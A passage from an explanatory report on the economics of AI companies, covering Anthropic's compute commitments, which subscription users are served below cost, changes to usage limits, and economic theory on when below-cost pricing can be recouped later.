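According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that a shortage of capacity sends customers to rivals, but that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. This caution had a cost in the third quarter, when Anthropic's short-term compute, at a 50% premium, cost about $1.7 billion more than it would have under long contracts. In the table, growing at the August and September pace instead of 8.5% a month costs about $18 billion over a year. Planning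 for low growth therefore looks sensible, but Anthropic's commitments have increased so much since then that slow growth would now mean a loss.

Anthropic is also trying to get firmer commitments from customers. Kahn reports that it offers large firms lower token prices if they sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Contracted revenue not yet recognised grew by $3 billion between June and September, but the total is still only a fifth of what Anthropic owes for compute over the next year.

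### Which contracts can Anthropic cancel?

Anthropic can leave some of these contracts early, but not the largest cloud ones. Tully puts the service and equipment contracts listed in the first filing at $630 billion, of which $441 billion (70%) cannot be cancelled. The main terms below come from Zinner and from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
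| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Same terms |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | Same terms, and it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX's AI division | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after first periods that end in January and March 2027 |

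If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Sean spreads the three cloud minimums evenly over their terms and gets about $34 billion a year, roughly half of what Anthropic owes over the next twelve months. The SpaceX contract is the most flexible of the large contracts. It will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, so leaving it would save up to $37 billion a year. Anthropic could leave around spring 2027 at the earliest. SpaceX can cancel on the same terms, so Anthropic could also lose this capacity at a bad moment.

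The $900.9 billion does not include Anthropic's agreement to buy capacity on Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Zinner notes that the table of commitments excludes this agreement because the price depends on delivery and other conditions.

The suppliers share a little of the risk. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) describes a new company, funded by banks and the investment firm Blackstone, that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults. This protects the lenders and makes the lease easier to finance, but Anthropic still owes the rent.

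Anthropic can pay for the next year even if growth stops. Sean counts $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus $14.8 billion of undrawn credit. This is 2.1 times the year's commitments, excluding any money from the share sale. Even the scenario in the top row of the earlier table would use only about a sixth of that total, so a slump in sales would have to last several years, with commitments still rising, before Anthropic ran out of money.

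Some of Anthropic's other financing would be harder to get in a slump. Google has agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, but Zinner reports that Google can defer part of this if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon's further $15 billion depends on Anthropic reaching milestones for compute capacity. Anthropic has beaten the revenue targets so far, but if it began to miss them, it would have less of this money just when its fixed costs were hardest to cover.

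## Which customers are served below cost?

Anthropic's customers as a group pay several times what they cost to serve, but some are served below cost. A programmer on a $200 plan who runs agents all day may use far more than $200 of compute, and free users pay nothing. These customers' prices are the most likely to change, so a forecaster needs to know how many there are and who pays for them in the meantime.

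| Who gets cheap usage | How | Who bears the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free users | They pay no fee | Paying customers and investors, or advertisers where the company shows ads |
| Heavy users of flat-rate plans | They pay the same fee as light users | Light users on the same plan, then investors |
| New customers | Introductory prices and credits | The company, as a marketing cost |
| The AI company itself | Cheap compute from a supplier that also owns shares in it | The supplier's shareholders |
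| Users of Google's and Meta's AI | Profits from advertising cover the losses | Google's and Meta's shareholders |

### How to test for a subsidy

Most claims about subsidised plans compare the fee with list prices, not with the cost of serving the usage. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison estimated that his monthly usage with each company would cost about $1,000 at API prices. If serving that usage costs 15% of the list price, the company spends $150. A $200 plan would then give the user an 80% discount and still leave the company $50 after serving costs.

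The answer also depends on whether the company has spare chips. If some would otherwise be idle, extra usage costs little more than the electricity. If every chip is busy, the company can't sell the tokens it gives subscribers through the API, and the $1,000 list price is a fair measure of what it gives up. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (GeekPark, 2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the company states there twice that demand exceeds its compute. So Anthropic may have good reason to tighten the limits even on a plan that makes money.

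### What heavy users consume

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* reports that, at list prices, a fully used $200 plan was worth about $8,000 a month from Anthropic and $14,000 from OpenAI. The newsletter Fireside Alpha (2026) summarises what seem to be later figures from the same firm, with OpenAI's plan at $12,000 and Anthropic's still at $8,000. Botfarm's *The True Price of a Claude Max Weekly Limit (in API Dollars)* gives a separate, lower estimate for Anthropic, of $2,250 for the $100 plan and $4,730 for the $200 plan.

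Estimates of the cost of serving this usage also differ. Alderson, a blogger writing in early 2026, put it at about 10% of list price by comparing the price of Claude Opus 4.6 with what independent providers charged for large open-weight models. This assumes that Opus is about the same size as those models, which Anthropic has never confirmed. Serving all of Anthropic's paid usage cost an average of about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026. SemiAnalysis seems to have used a higher figure, about 25% of list price. It calculated that Anthropic's $200 plan stops making money once a customer uses about 10% of the allowance, or $800 at list prices, which implies that $800 of usage costs $200 to serve. OpenAI's break-even point of 5.7% also implies a cost of 25%.

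| Full monthly allowance | Value at list prices | Cost at 10% of list | Cost at 15% | Cost at 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, $100 plan (Botfarm) | $2,250 | $225 | $338 | $563 |
| Claude, $200 plan (Botfarm) | $4,730 | $473 | $710 | $1,183 |
| Claude, $200 plan (SemiAnalysis) | $8,000 | $800 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| ChatGPT, $200 plan (SemiAnalysis) | $14,000 | $1,400 | $2,100 | $3,500 |

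Every estimated cost in the table is above the fee, so customers who use their whole allowance are subsidised. But the loss is much smaller than it would be if serving costs equalled list prices. For Anthropic's $200 plan, it is probably between $270 and $1,000 a month, compared with $7,800 at list prices.

The 25% column looks too high for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, metered usage brought in $13.1 billion, and serving all paying customers, including subscribers, cost $2.4 billion. Serving metered usage therefore cost at most about 18% of its revenue, and a smaller share of list price because some customers get discounts. This assumes that the $2.4 billion includes the compute behind sales through cloud partners. OpenAI has published no figures that would allow the same check.

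The two estimates for the $200 plan also differ on how it compares with the $100 plan. In 2025 Anthropic advertised the $200 plan as giving 20 times Pro's usage. 梦瑶 (2026), in *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封*, explains that the 20 applied to each five-hour window, and that the weekly allowance is 10 times Pro's. According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, the $100 plan gives five times Pro's usage in both. All three plans therefore cost $20 a month for each Pro-sized weekly allowance, and the $200 plan should be worth about twice the $100 plan, as Botfarm found. SemiAnalysis put the break-even point for Anthropic's cheaper plans at about 20%. At the same 25% cost, that makes the $100 plan worth about $2,000, a quarter of SemiAnalysis's $8,000 figure for the $200 plan. One of those two figures is probably wrong, or Anthropic has changed the allowances since.

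Most subscribers use much less than their limit. Alderson cites company data showing that the average developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used about $6 a day at list prices, and 90% used less than $12. That average is about $180 a month, which would cost Anthropic $18 to $27 if compute costs 10% to 15% of list price. Anthropic would roughly break even on this person on the $20 plan and make more than $70 on the $100 plan. These figures are from early 2026, and agents have probably become heavier users since.

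Subscribers as a group also paid more than they cost to serve. Subscriptions brought in $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, so even if subscribers had accounted for all $2.4 billion of serving costs, Anthropic would have had $0.8 billion left. If metered usage cost 10% of its revenue to serve, subscribers cost about $1.1 billion and the margin on subscriptions was about 66%.

### How a few users can make a plan lose money

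Suppose 100 people subscribe to a plan at $20 a month. Most use it lightly, and five run agents all day. The company then limits usage so that no subscriber can cost more than $150 a month to serve.

| Subscribers | Cost each | Total cost | Total cost with the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 light users | $5 | $400 | $400 |
| 15 regular users | $30 | $450 | $450 |
| 5 heavy users | $300 | $1,500 | $750 |
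| All 100 | | $2,350 | $1,600 |
| Fees | | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Result | | −$350 | +$400 |

Without the limit, the light users pay $1,200 more than they cost, and the other 20 cost $1,550 more than they pay. Investors cover the $350 difference. The limit turns this loss into a $400 profit without changing the fee. It halves what the five heavy users get for their $20, which doubles their effective price. The other 95 users wouldn't notice the limit.

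Raising the fee would be riskier. At $23.50 the plan breaks even if everyone stays, but light users get the least from it and are the most likely to leave. If 20 of them leave, revenue falls to $1,880 and costs fall to $2,250, so the plan loses $370, slightly more than before the increase.

The limit keeps the plan profitable only while heavy users are rare, which is the main weakness of flat fees for agents. A light user who starts running agents up to the limit costs $150 to serve instead of $5, so three such users would wipe out the $400 profit. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* argues that fixed fees for business customers worked only while most employees used a small part of what they paid for, and that automated scripts and agents ended this.

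The company would make $650 more a month if the five heavy users left, but it may still want to keep them. GeekPark notes that Anthropic relies on individual developers to try Claude and then persuade their employers to buy it. If one of the five users persuaded their employer to spend $1,000 a month on metered usage, at an 85% gross margin, the $850 of gross profit would cover the loss on all five.

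### Limits and usage billing since 2025

AI companies and the coding tools built on their models have mostly kept their headline fees and changed what the fees buy.

| Date | Product | Change | Effective price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | GitHub Copilot, $10 plan | 300 requests a month to the stronger models, then 4 cents each | Up for heavy users |
| June 2025 | Cursor, $20 plan | $20 of usage at API prices instead of 500 requests | Up for most users of the best models |
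| August 2025 | Claude subscriptions | Weekly limits on top of the five-hour ones | Up for the heaviest users |
| January 2026 | Claude subscriptions | Block on outside tools that logged in with a subscription | Up for users of those tools |
| Early 2026 | ChatGPT, free and Go plans | Advertisements | No change in the fee |
| Spring 2026 | Claude for large firms | Lower fee per employee, with all usage metered | Up for heavy users, down for light ones |
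| October 2026 | Claude, $200 plan | No five-hour limit for verified accounts | Down for some heavy users |

A usage charge raised the monthly price of Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's GitHub, from $10 to $38 for someone who made 1,000 requests to the stronger models ($10 plus 700 requests at 4 cents each). Cursor had charged $20 for 500 requests, or 4 cents each. It estimated that $20 at API prices would buy about 225 typical requests to Claude Sonnet 4, or 9 cents each, so the price per request more than doubled for users who chose that model. After complaints, Cursor apologised in July 2025 and offered refunds for unexpected charges.

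Cursor had less choice than Anthropic, because it buys Claude at or near list prices. The widely shared claim that a $200 Claude plan could use $5,000 of compute came from Cursor's internal analysis, according to Alderson. Cursor would have to pay Anthropic about $5,000 for that much usage, but the compute might cost Anthropic only $500. Cursor now charges a markup on API costs for cloud agents, according to Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*. Cursor has also built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which gives it more control over its costs.

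Anthropic expected its weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, the same proportion as the heavy users in the example above. It also complained that some subscribers broke its terms by sharing accounts or reselling access. If a $200 plan provides $8,000 of usage at API prices, a reseller could sell that usage at half price and make $3,800 a month. Anthropic would lose about $1,000 on the subscription, and up to $8,000 of API sales if the buyers would otherwise have paid full price. Its January 2026 block on outside tools dealt with a related problem, because those tools let customers run agents on a flat fee set for Anthropic's own products.

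The biggest change was for large firms. Forrester reports that under the old contracts, a firm paid $200 a month for each premium user and $40 for each standard one. Anthropic now charges $20 for technical users and $10 for others, and bills all usage separately. Employees on the Enterprise plan who don't use Claude Code cost their firms less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). GeekPark reports that the top 5% of those who do use Claude Code cost about 20 times as much, or roughly $1,500.

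| Employee | Usage at API prices | Old fee | New bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occasional user, not a programmer | $15 | $40 | $25 |
| Programmer, moderate use | $180 | $200 | $200 |
| Programmer, among the heaviest 5% | $1,500 | $200, if the old limits allowed it | $1,520 |

This is a price rise of more than sevenfold for the heaviest users, even though the fee per employee fell by 90%. Willison adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic moved large customers, who usually sign year-long deals, to API prices. If renewals are spread evenly through the year, only half of these customers would be paying the new prices after six months. Some of the growth in Anthropic's metered revenue in 2026 may therefore have come from higher effective prices, and that source of growth will end once every contract has renewed.

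Usage limits can also loosen. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for most subscribers to its $200 plan, now called Ultra, and left the weekly allowance unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). A subscriber whom the five-hour limit had held to 70% of the weekly allowance can now use all of it. If they do, their effective price falls by 30% and the cost of serving them rises by 43%. 梦瑶 mentions that a rival, apparently OpenAI, had doubled the allowance for its Plus subscribers a day earlier. Competition can evidently lower the effective price for some users in the same year that the price rises for others.

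Anthropic's terms let it add further weekly or monthly usage caps at its own discretion, so it can raise the effective price of a subscription almost immediately. It warns investors in its prospectus that changes to usage limits can hurt its reputation, and that some changes have already led to accusations of inadequate or misleading disclosure.

### Introductory prices and credits

Forrester puts the API discounts in Anthropic's old business contracts at 10% to 15%. Those customers still paid more than they cost to serve, since a 15% discount on usage that costs 15% of the list price to serve leaves a gross margin of 82%. Usage covered by free credits is served below cost, but Anthropic loses much less than the credits' face value. Some of its plans include monthly API credits, and a $100 credit costs it about $15 in compute if the customer spends it all.

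New models can also start in a subscription and later move to metered billing. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5, then its most expensive model, in its paid plans only until 22 June 2026, and to charge for it by usage after that unless it had enough capacity. Tom's Guide reports that the model was withdrawn within days of its launch, so the plan was never tested. The $100 plan now includes Fable, with a separate weekly limit that keeps most of the allowance for cheaper models. Fable's list prices are $10 and $50 per million input and output tokens, 2.5 times the $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5.

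### Free users and advertising

In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, of whom 50 million paid for a consumer subscription, or about 17 free users for every subscriber. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. If so, serving each free user cost $4 to $5 that year, or about 40 cents a month. Each subscriber would then have to cover about $7 a month for free users, on top of the cost of their own usage.

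Advertising lets OpenAI recover some of the cost of serving free users without charging them. It would have to bring in about $5 a year per free user to cover the full cost. If it brought in $2, paying customers and investors would still cover the other $3. The Go plan, a cheap subscription, also carries advertisements, so OpenAI earns both subscription and advertising revenue from its users. Advertising revenue needs a separate forecast because it depends on how many people use ChatGPT and how often, and hardly at all on token prices.

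Anthropic has promised not to show advertisements in Claude, so its free users are purely a marketing cost. GeekPark found that Anthropic records their compute under sales and marketing, on which it spent $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. If cloud partners kept a fifth of the sales they handled, their fees were about $1.6 billion of that. Free users then cost at most $2.2 billion, or 14% of revenue, and probably much less, because the total also includes staff and advertising. Anthropic cautions that some free users may never pay, and that free access may reduce sales of its paid plans.

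### Suppliers and parent companies

An AI company can also sell usage cheaply because someone else pays for part of its compute. OpenAI's discount from Microsoft, described earlier, is the clearest case. Investment by a supplier is harder to classify. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists a $5 billion investment in April 2026 by Amazon, one of Anthropic's main cloud suppliers. If Amazon paid a fair price for the shares and charges its usual price for the compute, neither company is subsidising the other.

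Amazon could still afford to overpay for Anthropic's shares. Suppose it invests $5 billion, Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's cloud, and providing the service costs Amazon $3 billion. Amazon has then spent a net $3 billion, so it gains if the shares are worth more than that. A supplier may therefore accept a share price that other investors would refuse, which lets the AI company raise money on better terms even though its compute bill looks normal.

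Google and Meta can support their AI services from advertising profits. Google also runs its Gemini model on its own chips and can offer it inside Search, Android and its office software. The Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users in August 2026. Serving a free user may cost OpenAI 40 cents a month. If Gemini's cost is the same and the app keeps people using Google Search, the extra search advertising might cover it. Outsiders can't test this, because Google doesn't publish separate accounts for Gemini. Since advertising can support Gemini, OpenAI and Anthropic can't count on Google to raise prices when their own investors want a profit.

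### How much revenue depends on flat fees

| Period | Metered usage | Subscriptions | Subscriptions' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 17% |
| First half of 2026 | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 20% |
| First nine months of 2026 | $26.3 billion | $6.9 billion | 21% |

Anthropic's subscription revenue has grown slightly faster than its metered revenue, despite the tighter limits. Subscription revenue includes the fees that firms pay per employee, so individual subscribers supply less than 21% of the company's revenue. If Anthropic had charged 25% more for every subscription and kept every customer, its revenue for the nine months would have been only about 5% higher. Ending the subsidy to heavy users would therefore reduce its costs more than it would raise its revenue, and would free chips for metered customers.

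OpenAI depends more on subscriptions than Anthropic does. If its 50 million consumer subscribers each paid between $10 and $20 a month, they brought in $6 billion to $12 billion a year, or a quarter to a half of its run rate of about $25 billion at the end of March 2026. A forecaster who misjudges how subscribers respond to tighter limits would therefore make a much larger error for OpenAI.

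## When does it pay a company to price low first and raise prices later?

Selling below cost can be a sound investment if enough of the customers it attracts stay and later pay more than they cost to serve. The later margin has to make up for the customers who leave and for the wait, since a dollar earned later is worth less than a dollar spent today. The company breaks even when

loss per customer now = share of customers retained × discount factor × later margin per customer

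Suppose a customer costs $10 a year to serve and pays $6, so the company loses $4. If 60% of customers remain a year later and a dollar earned then is worth $0.90 today (a discount factor of 0.9), each remaining customer has to bring in a margin of $4 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9) = $7.41 to recover the loss.

If the cost is still $10, the price has to rise to $17.41, almost three times the opening price of $6. If the cost has fallen to $3, a price of $10.41 is enough. If the cost per unit of usage has fallen to $3 but each customer uses twice as much, serving each customer costs $6 and the price has to be $13.41. The customer's bill then more than doubles, but the price per unit rises only from $6 to $6.70.

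| Customers retained | Later price, cost still $10 | Later price, cost falls to $3 | Later price, unit cost falls to $3 and usage doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $15.56 | $8.56 | $11.56 |
| 60% | $17.41 | $10.41 | $13.41 |
| 40% | $21.11 | $14.11 | $17.11 |
| 20% | $32.22 | $25.22 | $28.22 |

The share of customers who stay depends on the later price, because a higher price drives more of them away. If 60% stayed, the company would need to charge $17.41 to recover its loss. But if 60% would stay at $10 and only 40% at $17.41, it would need $21.11, and even fewer would pay that. If too many customers leave as the price rises, no price recovers the loss.

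Delaying the price rise also increases the margin the company needs later. If it keeps the price at $6 for a second year, it loses another $4 on each remaining customer, and only 36% of the original customers are left to pay more in the third year. If the company has only that year to recover its losses, it needs a margin of $21.12 on each of them.

### Switching costs

Customers stay after a price rise mainly because leaving would take money, time or effort, or mean losing a benefit. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the examples of closing a bank account, learning new software and giving up an airline's frequent-flyer rewards.

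The basic model in Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) has two identical companies and one customer who buys twice. Suppose each company spends $10 every time it serves the customer, and switching companies costs the customer $4. In the second period the rival can't profitably charge less than $10, so the company that already has the customer can charge just under $14. Both companies foresee this and compete the opening price down to $6. The customer pays $20 over the two periods, which equals the cost of serving them twice. Farrell and Klemperer see "nothing predatory" in the opening price, since it results from competition and gives the customer the later profit in advance as a discount.

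They also describe a market where new customers arrive every year and rivals can enter freely. If 60% of customers stay each year, the discount factor is 0.9 and switching costs $7.41, new customers pay $6 and existing ones pay $13.41. Existing customers paid $17.41 in the first example, but here entrants keep offering $6 to anyone who will move, so nobody pays more than $6 plus the cost of switching. The company still breaks even because it earns $3.41 on each remaining customer every year instead of $7.41 once.

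A customer who is already locked in is therefore worth $7.41 in total, however many years they stay. The economist Crémer and co-authors found something similar for an established company that faces new entrants in every period. If all its customers have the same switching cost, it earns the same total profit as it would in a single period. A forecaster who counts the full switching cost as profit every year will badly overestimate the value of lock-in.

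A company can charge new customers less than existing ones only if it can tell them apart. If it has to charge everyone the same, its best price depends on how many locked-in customers it has. Suppose a company would lose 100 new customers, worth $5 each, by raising its price by $2. If it has 1,000 locked-in customers, it gains $2,000 from them and loses $500, so it raises the price. If it has only 100, it gains $200, so it keeps the price low. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. It lets small companies grow at the expense of large ones, unless size also lowers costs.

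Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices on average. *Bargains Followed by Bargains* (2016), however, argues that two-period models exaggerate the later price rise. In a market that goes on indefinitely, a company is always trying to win new customers as well as profit from old ones, and switching costs can make it compete harder. Klemperer concedes that there is little convincing empirical evidence on whether switching costs raise profits.

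Switching costs are also hard to measure. One study that Farrell and Klemperer cite estimated the cost of changing breakfast cereal brands at $3.43, more than the price of a box of any brand. Another estimated the cost of moving a Norwegian bank loan at about 4% of the loan. Farrell and Klemperer caution that studies like these mostly assume customers ignore future prices when they choose a supplier.

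### Network effects and two-sided markets

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. The effect is direct for a telephone network and indirect for a computer operating system, whose users attract software developers. Early customers are then worth more to the company than they pay, because they bring in others. If every two customers in the first example also attract one new customer who pays the full later price, the margin needed falls from $7.41 to $4.04.

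A company can earn back an early discount from the same customers or from later ones. Switching costs let it raise prices for the customers who got the discount. If its product has network effects, it can also charge more to people who join once everyone else has. Farrell and Klemperer describe markets with network effects as unstable at first, when a small lead can grow until one network has nearly all the users. After that, it is very hard for new companies to enter. They quote a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, then head of Intel, that a new product incompatible with the old one must be "ten times better" to replace it.

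Pricing low first pays only if a company owns the network. If any company can sell a compatible product, the company that funded the early discounts can't keep the later profits. The effect is also weaker when customers use several networks at once, which economists call multi-homing. When the Bell company refused to connect its early American telephone network to those of independent companies, some customers subscribed to both Bell and an independent company.

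In some markets a company never has to raise its low price, because it can charge another group of customers instead. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) defines a two-sided market as one where it matters how a platform divides its charges between two groups of users, as well as how much it charges in total. Video game companies, for example, have sold consoles cheaply to players and earned their money from game developers.

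Suppose a console maker has 100 players who each cost it $10 and pay $6, and developers pay it $5 for each player they can reach. Its profit is $100. If it charges players $8, only 60 stay, developers pay $3 per player because the audience is smaller, and profit falls to $60. A forecaster who expected the price to rise because players pay less than they cost would be wrong. OpenAI's advertisements for free users work the same way if they bring in enough revenue.

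### When selling more lowers the cost

Companies often get better at making something by making more of it, which economists call learning by doing. Suppose each doubling of a company's total output cuts its cost per unit by 20%. A service that costs $10 to provide at first costs $8 after one doubling, $6.40 after two and $5.12 after three. The company can charge $6 throughout and make a profit on each sale from the third doubling on.

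Some of a company's early losses are only apparent, because the experience it gains from early sales lowers its later costs. If selling one more unit today costs $10 but saves $5 on later units, the sale really costs $5, and a price of $6 is profitable. Selling more also keeps sales, and therefore experience, from rivals.

Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, modelled two companies that sell to a series of buyers and learn to lower their costs with each sale. Under some conditions the leader's advantage grows, because its lower costs win it more sales, which lower its costs further. Learning can also leave the companies worse off. If the trailing company has fixed costs that it could avoid by leaving the market, the leader may cut its price to push it out.

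So a price below cost is a poor test of a company's motive. In *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* (Cabral and Riordan, 1997), pricing below cost is neither necessary nor sufficient for predation, meaning low prices that pay off only by harming a rival. For example, a company might have a unit cost of $3 and normally charge $9. If it charges $5 to ruin a rival whose unit cost is $8, it is acting as a predator even though it still makes $2 on each sale. The company that charged $6 for a unit with a true cost of $5, on the other hand, may not have planned to harm a rival.

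Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to a company's own sales, such as cheaper chips. The company then has no reason to sell at a loss today unless the customers it gains will stay, because the cost will fall anyway. Suppose the cost falls from $10 to $3 after a year and the price stays at $6. If 60% of customers remain each year, the later profits are worth $3.52 today, slightly less than the $4 first-year loss. If 70% remain, they are worth $5.11. Both figures assume the company can still charge $6 after its rivals' costs have fallen too.

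### What blocks recoupment

The break-even condition gives the price a company needs, but the company can charge at most a rival's price plus the customer's cost of switching. The next table compares the two prices for the same $4 loss, assuming that 60% of customers stay and the company has one later year to earn the loss back.

| Later situation | Rival's price | Switching cost | Most the company can charge | Recovered, of the $4 lost |
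| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both companies' costs stay at $10 | $10 | $7.41 | $17.41 | $4.00 |
| Both companies' costs stay at $10 | $10 | $2 | $12 | $1.08 |
| Both companies' costs fall to $3 | $3 | $2 | $5 | $1.08 |
| Only the company's own cost falls to $3 | $10 | $2 | $12 | $4.86 |
| Both costs stay at $10, and investors pay for the rival's losses | $6 | $2 | $8 | Nothing |

In the third row, the company's cost has fallen by 70%, but it recovers no more of its loss than in the second row, and its price falls below the opening $6. When every company gets the same cost reduction, most of the benefit goes to customers. In the fourth row, only one company gets the reduction, and it more than recovers its loss even though the switching cost is just as low. Free entry has a similar effect to an efficient rival. Even after every existing rival has left, a newcomer with a cost of $10 can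 force the price down to $12.

The last row shows why a rival's funding matters. If the company charges more than $8, it loses its customers, and at $8 it loses money on each of them, so it does better to let them go. It can keep prices low until the rival runs out of money, but each extra year raises the margin it needs later. If both companies have patient investors, both can lose money for years without either gaining the power to raise prices.

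It is hard to recover early losses from customers who use several suppliers, because these customers have already done most of the work of switching. They can also move usage elsewhere without cancelling. If 60% of customers remain but each moves half their usage to another supplier, the company keeps only 30% of its original business. The margin it needs per customer's worth of usage then rises to $14.81, even though it still has 60% of its customers.

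Large buyers can protect themselves in advance by asking for a long contract that fixes the later price, or by insisting on a second supplier. Farrell and Klemperer note that US government agencies pressed mainframe makers in the late 1970s to make their machines compatible with rivals'. Very low opening prices can also attract customers who leave as soon as the offer ends, so a company probably keeps a smaller share of bargain hunters than of customers who paid the full price.

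### Predatory pricing and the recoupment test

American courts consider a similar question in cases about low prices. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993). In 1980 the cigarette maker Liggett began selling unbranded cigarettes at about 30% below the price of branded ones. Brown & Williamson, a larger competitor, entered the same market in 1984 and undercut Liggett. Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to force Liggett to raise its prices, which would protect the profits on branded cigarettes. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision.

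A company that sues over a rival's low prices has to prove that the prices were below an appropriate measure of the rival's cost, and that the rival had a reasonable prospect of earning back its losses. In *Brooke Group*, Liggett sued Brown & Williamson over its cheap cigarettes. Both sides accepted average variable cost as the measure, which for an AI company would be close to serving cost. The US Supreme Court accepted that a jury could find Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for 18 months. Liggett still lost, because the evidence did not show that Brown & Williamson could later push prices above a competitive level. Cheap cigarettes had kept gaining market share, from about 4% in 1984 to 15% in 1989.

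A forecaster can also use the Court's reasoning as a checklist. The relevant factors are how long the losses last, how much money each side has, whether new companies can easily enter, and whether the company has enough capacity to serve its rivals' customers. Later profits must cover both the loss and the time value of the money, which the discount factor accounts for in the break-even condition. The Court was especially doubtful about recoupment where several companies would share the benefit. Brown & Williamson had 11% to 12% of the market, so the industry would have had to earn about $9 in extra profit for every $1 Brown & Williamson had spent on low prices.

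The US Supreme Court reasoned that customers get a bargain if a company never recovers its losses from low prices, and that a strict rule against low prices would discourage ordinary price cuts. In 2007 it applied the same test to companies that bid up the price of an input to hurt rivals, in *Weyerhaeuser Company v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Company, Inc.*

Khan (2017), who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* that the test for predatory pricing fails for online platforms. Amazon had chosen to sell below cost, and had grown enormously while making little profit. Khan thought that investors who reward growth over profit make predatory pricing rational, and that a platform can recoup its losses in ways the test misses, such as through other products or higher fees for its suppliers. She proposed that courts presume below-cost pricing by a dominant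 platform to be predatory.

Atkinson and Ward (2023) reject this in *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform*. CEI's edition argues that Amazon's pricing wasn't predatory and benefited consumers, and that Khan's proposed presumption is unnecessary and harmful. Econlib's *Should Antitrust Be Used Against Amazon* praises Khan's survey of the law but finds a "glaring hole" in how she treats the Standard Oil case, a classic example of alleged predation. The economist John McGee argued in 1958 that Standard Oil mostly bought its rivals, because buying them cost less than a price war.

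Hemphill and Weiser, in *Beyond Brooke Group*, take a position between the two. They point out that the Court adopted its framework without hearing arguments for and against it, but think plaintiffs can still win under it with good evidence about a particular market.

Khan's point about investors is right, but in the first example their patience matters less than customer retention. If patient investors raise the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.97, the margin needed falls from $7.41 to $6.87. Raising the retained share from 60% to 80% instead lowers it to $5.56. Rivals can also raise money from patient investors, which can make recoupment harder. Khan's point about other products is stronger, because a forecaster who looks only at the subsidised product could miss the recoupment.

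### How to tell the cases apart

A $6 price for a service that costs $10 could be any of the cases below, and they lead to very different later prices.

| Reason for the low price | What an outsider can observe | Likely later price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching costs | New customers pay less than existing ones, and few leave after a price rise | Up for existing customers |
| Network effects | People choose the product because others use it, few use a second one, and one company's share keeps growing | Up once one network dominates |
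| Two-sided market | Another group pays more as the number of cheap users grows | Stays low for the cheap side |
| Learning by doing | The company's cost falls with its own sales, faster than its rivals' costs | Flat or down, with a growing margin |
| Predation | Rivals leave or stop cutting prices, newcomers can't replace them, and the company has capacity to spare | Up after rivals leave |
| No route to recoupment | Customers use several suppliers and leave when discounts end, while investors cover the losses | Up when the money runs short, with many customers lost |

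A company may raise prices because it is short of cash, so a price rise alone doesn't show that its customers are locked in. Farrell and Klemperer cite research on American supermarkets, where the chains with the tightest finances raised prices more than others during recessions, giving up future customers for immediate cash. If customers are locked in, few should leave after the rise and the total margin should grow. A company short of cash may get a better margin for a few months while its customers leave.

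The most useful number, the share of customers retained, is usually the hardest to find. Companies often publish total customer counts, which don't show retention. A company with 1,000 customers at the end of each of two years may have kept 900 and added 100, or kept 400 and added 600. With a $4 loss on each new customer and a discount factor of 0.9, the first company needs a later margin of $4.94 per retained customer to break even, and the second needs $11.11. Retention measured while prices are low will overstate how many customers stay once prices rise.

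## What happened to prices on earlier platforms that grew on subsidies?

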